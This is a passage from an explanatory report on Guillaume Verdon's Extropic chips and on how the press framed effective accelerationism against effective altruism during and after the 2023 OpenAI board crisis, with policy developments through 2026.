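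On these figures, the account grew by about a third in a very short time. Some of that growth is surely due to Forbes, but nobody can say how much. The first figure is a round number Verdon gave from memory, and this report has no record of how fast he was gaining followers in November, when people were arguing about accelerationism every day because of the OpenAI crisis. The days after publication also brought his own announcement, the funding news and a wave of protest from other writers. Daily follower counts for both founders would help, because bayeslord belonged to the same movement but stayed anonymous. If bayeslord's account grew as fast as Verdon's that week, the movement was attracting the new followers. If it grew more slowly, Verdon probably gained followers because he was named.

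### What Extropic has built

Extropic's first prototype used superconductors, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors*. The company has since moved to ordinary transistors. Its basic component is the "pbit", a tiny circuit that thermal noise flips at random between 0 and 1. A normal chip spends energy suppressing such noise. Extropic's chips use it, and control only how often each pbit comes up 1. In simplified form:

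P(pbit = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the pbit's own bias plus a weighted sum of the states of the pbits connected to it. The pbit comes up 1 half the time when x is 0 and about 88% of the time when x is 2. The chip updates the pbits in groups in which no two are directly connected. Over many rounds, the network settles into producing some patterns much more often than others. Training adjusts the weights until the frequent patterns resemble the data, such as images of handwritten digits. A GPU can do the same job, but it has to calculate the probabilities, generate random numbers and keep moving data to and from memory.

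In the autumn of 2025 Extropic announced the X0, its first silicon chip of this kind, and published THRML, free software for programming such hardware. The company has since shipped dozens of desktop machines built around the X0. The partners who received early chips included leading AI labs, weather-modelling start-ups and representatives of several governments, according to the report quoted in Briefly. In the summer of 2026, Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) introduced two more pieces of software and a much larger chip, the Z1. The Z1 has 269,568 pbits, each connected to sixteen others, and uses less than a watt.

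Extropic writes that its approach can be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as GPUs "for the right workloads". Customers can't yet check this on the company's Z1 chip, because Extropic has only just finished the design and sent it for manufacture. It promises early access in 2027. The papers it cites on image generation and drug discovery estimate what a chip like the Z1 could do.

Size is another problem. Each Z1 chip has 215,904 adjustable connection weights. The billion-pbit cluster that Extropic plans for 2027 would need about 3,700 chips and hold roughly 800 million weights, while Extropic says today's leading AI models have trillions. The comparison is rough, because the two kinds of model work differently and a chip can load new weights as it runs. But it helps explain why Extropic is asking developers to invent new algorithms for its hardware, and why it can't simply offer to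 run existing chatbots more cheaply.

Extropic's largest funding offer has come from the US government. On 29 July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a non-binding letter of intent with the Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, to get the first Z1 clusters running and to manufacture a successor, the Z1.5, in an American factory. The money depends on a final agreement and on technical milestones. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Wallstreetcn's *美国将向七家科技公司提供8.74亿美元研发资金 并取得其少数股权* reports that Extropic is one of seven companies sharing $874 million, and that the government will take a minority stake in each.

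Verdon had told Fridman that he preferred capitalism to giving the government money and letting officials decide where it should go. In the 2026 announcement, he said he was "proud to partner with the Trump Administration". A minority stake in a small chip company is far from the AI cartel he had warned about, but it is hardly separation of AI and state. The deal also suggests that his three years of notoriety as Beff Jezos hadn't deterred federal officials.

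Notoriety may not have been necessary either. Normal Computing, a rival also founded in 2022 by former Google and Palantir staff, had neither a famous anonymous account nor a Forbes exposé. It has still taped out its own thermodynamic prototype, and Fortune (2026) reported in March that it had raised $50 million. Normal also makes software for designing conventional chips, which probably explains some of its investors' interest, so the comparison can't show how much Beff Jezos helped Extropic.

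## How the press set effective accelerationism against effective altruism

Podcast hosts who interviewed Verdon mostly let him describe e/acc in his own terms, but newspapers and magazines usually introduced it as one side of a fight with effective altruism over the future of AI. They were already doing this before Forbes named him, largely because of the OpenAI board crisis.

### Coverage before and after 1 December

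Business Insider covered the movement in July 2023. In September, The Irish Times (2023) described it as an "obscure philosophy" and tried to explain it. The Information followed in October with an article whose headline quoted someone calling it a cult. After Andreessen published his manifesto that month, Gizmodo called the anonymous Beff Jezos "key to the movement", and Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reported that Silicon Valley was "taking sides" on the speed and oversight of AI.

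Accelerationists began naming the two sides within hours of OpenAI's board dismissing Altman. *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* (Dodds) reports that eight hours after the announcement, an entrepreneur named Christian Lewis told his followers on X that "we really are at war now" with the doomers. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" the next afternoon. *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) covered that post in Fortune on Sunday 19 November. It also quoted an account identified only as Beff Jezos, which advised people to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". Lichtenberg acknowledged that the public still didn't know exactly why the board had acted, but he wrote that a tension between accelerationists and doomers was embedded in OpenAI's structure. Fortune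 had therefore adopted the framing within two days of the dismissal, and twelve days before the Forbes story.

Molly White rejected this contrast between the two movements in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which discusses the OpenAI crisis but never mentions Verdon. The best-known article that does name him is Kevin Roose's New York Times column. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kevin Roose explains Effective Accelerationism (e/acc) in AI* (2023) summarised it the day it ran. Four days later, Truthdig published *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a long critique by the philosopher Émile P. Torres. Articles by Julia Steinberg in The Free Press and Dodds in The Independent followed.

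| Date | Article | Two opposed camps? | OpenAI crisis? | Forbes identification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | Axios | Yes, on speed and oversight | Had not happened | Not yet out |
| 19 November 2023 | Lichtenberg, Fortune | Yes, accelerationists and doomers | Yes | Not yet out |
| Undated, after the crisis | Citation Needed | Describes the framing and rejects it | Yes | No |
| 10 December 2023 | Roose, New York Times | Yes, e/acc and EA | Not in the syndicated text | Yes |
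| 14 December 2023 | Truthdig | Yes, but as a "family dispute" | Yes | Yes |
| 19 December 2023 | The Free Press | Yes, e/acc and EA | Yes | Yes |
| 7 February 2024 | Dodds, The Independent | Yes, then questions it | Yes | Yes |

The press set the two camps against each other both before and after the Forbes story of 1 December. Forbes added the name, age and career of the man behind the Beff Jezos account, whereas Lichtenberg had only the account to write about. The story may well have increased the amount of coverage, but seven articles can't show whether it did. Roose mentions it as the previous week's news, but he opens with the November nightclub party, while Torres and Steinberg open with Altman's dismissal.

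Writers who discussed why effective accelerationism was getting attention credited OpenAI. White wrote that the phrase "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream when the company split over Altman. Torres, who knew about the Forbes story, wrote that the movement received "a burst of momentum" from Altman's return. Within days of the story, Mowshowitz complained that the argument about AI had become a cesspool and blamed the fight over OpenAI's board. The New Atlantis pointed to earlier events, the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 and a March 2023 open letter asking AI labs to pause for at least six months. It used the Forbes identification only in a photo caption.

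Roose is the only reporter who judged how the naming affected the movement. He thought it had taken away some of e/acc's mystique but did not seem to have dampened its followers' enthusiasm. That is a reasonable first impression, but he published it nine days after the story, and Verdon had declined to speak to him. People who already had "e/acc" in their profiles were also the least likely to be put off. Roose could not yet know whether the story had attracted or repelled people hearing of the movement for the first time.

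### Raimondo's warning

The day after the Forbes story, President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, criticised the movement at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. The Commerce Department's *Secretary Raimondo to Participate in Reagan National Defense Forum* gives the date of her appearance as Saturday 2 December. The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging* quotes her describing a view in Silicon Valley, "this 'move fast and break things,' effective acceleration", and adding, "We can't embrace that with AI, it's too dangerous."

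There is no evidence that the story prompted her remark, despite the timing. The Reagan Foundation's *RNDF 2023 Welcomes the Honorable Gina M. Raimondo* (2023) had announced on 25 October that she would appear. She didn't mention Verdon, got the movement's name slightly wrong, and paired it with a much older Silicon Valley slogan. Two weeks of news about OpenAI would explain her words at least as well.

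Steinberg presented the remark as a sign that effective altruists dominated policy discussions in Washington, but Raimondo had other reasons for caution. According to Fortune (2023), she told chip executives at the same event that national security mattered more than short-term revenue. She also warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip to get around her export limits and the new chip could still run AI for China, she would control it "the very next day". An official can hold these views without any interest in effective altruism, so Raimondo does not fit an account with only two camps.

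### What the camps disagree about

The framing does describe a real disagreement. Torres, who dislikes both movements, notes that the accelerationists' opponents are really longtermists, the part of EA that gives great weight to the far future. Many longtermists believe that AGI will probably kill everyone if companies build it before researchers know how to align it. They think safety research is behind, so they want governments to slow the companies down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, has called for a worldwide ban backed by military force.

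Verdon put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", although he refused to give Fridman an estimate. If he is right, a pause in AI development would not prevent a catastrophe and would delay any benefits from AI. Most accelerationists also distrust governments enough to prefer markets even if the danger is real.

The two sides also disagree about open models. Accelerationists want developers to release advanced systems freely, so that if one AI turns dangerous, a thousand good ones can oppose it. Torres compares this to the National Rifle Association's argument that a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. The accelerationists' argument works only if defence is about as easy as attack. A thousand helpful AI systems might quickly repair software that one malicious system had broken into, but they would be much less use against an engineered virus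 that spread faster than anyone could make a vaccine. Developers also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Some of the disagreement about extinction may come from different definitions of existential risk. Verdon says e/acc aims to "minimize existential risk to life itself, as a ...". If conscious machines outlived humanity, life in his sense would continue, so he could consider that future likely and still call the existential risk close to zero. Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky wasn't sure what he and Verdon would debate, because they seemed to expect the same outcome and differ only on whether it was terrible. But they also disagree about the facts, since Verdon has dismissed the idea that AI will lead to "our doom" as "fictitious stories".

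### Who doesn't fit

Most people who put "e/acc" in their profiles probably didn't share Verdon's relaxed view of human replacement. Mowshowitz cited surveys in which perhaps 15% of them endorsed it. That rough figure fits the people Dodds interviewed. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who organised an e/acc gathering, liked the idea of serving the thermodynamic will of the universe. The investor Nick Davidov, also a supporter, said e/acc was about solving problems "here and now", and worried about clerical workers in Pakistan and Indonesia losing their jobs.

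The Forbes story may have changed the coverage partly by naming a founder, which encouraged articles about his beliefs. Torres spends many paragraphs on Verdon's physics, and Ellen Huet of Bloomberg concentrated on his post-humanism. Readers could easily have concluded that everyone who used the label wanted machines to inherit the Earth. Still, the doctrine was easy enough to find before anyone knew who had written it. White had quoted the founders' line about having no allegiance to biology, without using Verdon's name.

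Mowshowitz pointed out that the people accelerationists called "decels" were mostly far more enthusiastic about technology than the public. Almost everyone he knew who feared extinction from AI strongly supported nuclear power, for example. He thought that anyone who asked "are you pro acceleration or a doomer?" had almost certainly picked a side already, or they would have asked a better question. He also thought the name-calling would backfire, because accelerationists were insulting their natural allies and would find the general public much less friendly.

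The press also had trouble sorting individuals into camps. Lichtenberg placed Elon Musk at the head of the doomers in November 2023. By April 2025, Musk was the subject of The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025), which describes effective accelerationism as a common attitude in the tech circles that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier knows.

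White objects that the framing leaves out most of the people affected by AI. She argues that readers who expect a superintelligence to either kill them or cure every disease will pay less attention to the hidden, badly paid work behind AI systems, to biased algorithms, or to artists losing control of their work. This suits the companies that profit from AI. She also notes that the vast majority of people who care about developing AI responsibly are not effective altruists. Prospect also discusses whose worldview chatbots absorb. It describes a Washington Post investigation, with the Allen Institute for AI, of a collection of text from 15 million websites that developers had used to train language models.

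Torres agrees with White and says that on a map of ideologies five feet wide, e/acc and EA would be about an inch apart, while AI ethics, the study of harms such as bias and exploitation, would be about three feet from both. Supporters of both e/acc and longtermism want civilisation to spread through space, accept that posthuman beings may replace people, and want to maximise something, whether energy use or the total value of conscious lives.

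The map helps compare their hopes for the distant future, but it is misleading on policy. Two people can both want a galaxy full of digital minds and still disagree about whether to ban the next AI model, which is the question a legislature would have to vote on. Some safety researchers are also concerned with present harms. Andrew Critch, who runs an AI safety company, told Dodds that people from across society should be able to reject a dangerous system before anyone builds it, and that the same fairness should apply to today's AI.

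Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, drew on both camps. In an essay published shortly before the Forbes story, he agreed with accelerationists that technology has done enormous good and that concentrated power is dangerous, but he also thought AI could end human control of the future. He proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines and secure software, an approach he called d/acc. This addresses the weakness in the argument that good AIs will stop bad ones, which assumes that defence is already easier, by trying to make it easier. Mowshowitz, who called the e/acc manifesto's brand of optimism a strawman, thought Buterin's version was promising.

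### Distrust at OpenAI

The two-camp framing fits the OpenAI crisis less well than the arguments on X. Steinberg wrote that two of the directors who removed Altman supported effective altruism, and a source told her that almost all of the employees who threatened to leave were of "the e/acc mindset". But one unnamed person can't know the philosophy of hundreds of people, and the employees may have had other reasons to want Altman back. Altman doesn't clearly belong to either camp. He had joked with Beff Jezos and pushed OpenAI to release products quickly, but he had also asked governments to regulate AI and warned them that it could threaten humanity's existence.

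A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part in the decision. The directors feared that Altman was gathering power and making himself impossible to supervise. Employees had accused him of dishonest and sometimes "psychologically abusive" behaviour. Altman denied trying to manipulate the board but admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in his conflicts with it. The source's account matches the board's original complaint about candour. However, people close to the board had reason to prefer this account, because an argument about honesty sounds better than one about ideology.

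Reporters were still asking about Altman's honesty more than two years later. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word New Yorker article with a headline about whether he could be trusted. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses the article's material on possible fraud, safety and alignment at OpenAI, and Altman's dealings in the Gulf. These subjects make distrust of Altman a more convincing explanation of the crisis than a conflict between two philosophies, but they don't prove what each director was thinking in November 2023.

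The directors' distrust of Altman is also hard to separate from their fear of AI. A director who believes that a company's product could kill millions of people has more reason than most to insist on an honest chief executive. Effective altruism may have made some directors less willing to tolerate Altman's conduct, even if it wasn't the reason they objected to it. Hendrycks, the safety researcher, drew a bleaker lesson, telling Dodds that commercial competition would shape AI far more than anybody's ideology.

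### The label after 2023

The writer Alexey Guzey predicted in December 2023 that e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024. Mowshowitz expected people to adopt a different label within a year. Guzey was wrong, at least literally. After Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024, Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name. The Irish Times was still explaining the term to readers five months later. In May 2025, *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (Beall, 2025) proposed uniting "acceleration and altruism" in a plan that combined export controls, military use of AI and diplomacy with China.

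By 2026 critics were often attacking something broader than e/acc. Mind Matters (2026) treated e/acc as a recent branch of the accelerationism that Nick Land began. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, wrote about a "cult of AI" and grouped effective altruism and longtermism with transhumanism and several other beliefs, much as Torres does. She therefore blames the accelerationists' old enemies, among others, for the rush to build AGI. Verdon's hosts still used the name e/acc, as Hsu did that July. Counting the X profiles that contained "e/acc" each year would show whether ordinary followers had dropped it.

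In December 2023, two months after Biden's executive order on AI, Steinberg described effective altruists as dominant in Washington. In January 2025 Trump signed an order removing regulatory and financial barriers to AI development, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, which is hostile to his policy. Later orders made it easier to build the infrastructure AI needs and promoted exports of American AI. Congress refused to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, so Trump tried to impose the ban by executive order in December 2025.

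Accelerationists wanted much of this, but they were not solely responsible for it. Roose had called their opposition to regulation "standard techno-libertarian gospel", and powerful investors and companies had their own reasons to lobby against rules. Some of Trump's aims were also hard to reconcile with leaving AI to the market. He sought American dominance of the technology, and one of his orders tried to prevent what he called "woke AI".
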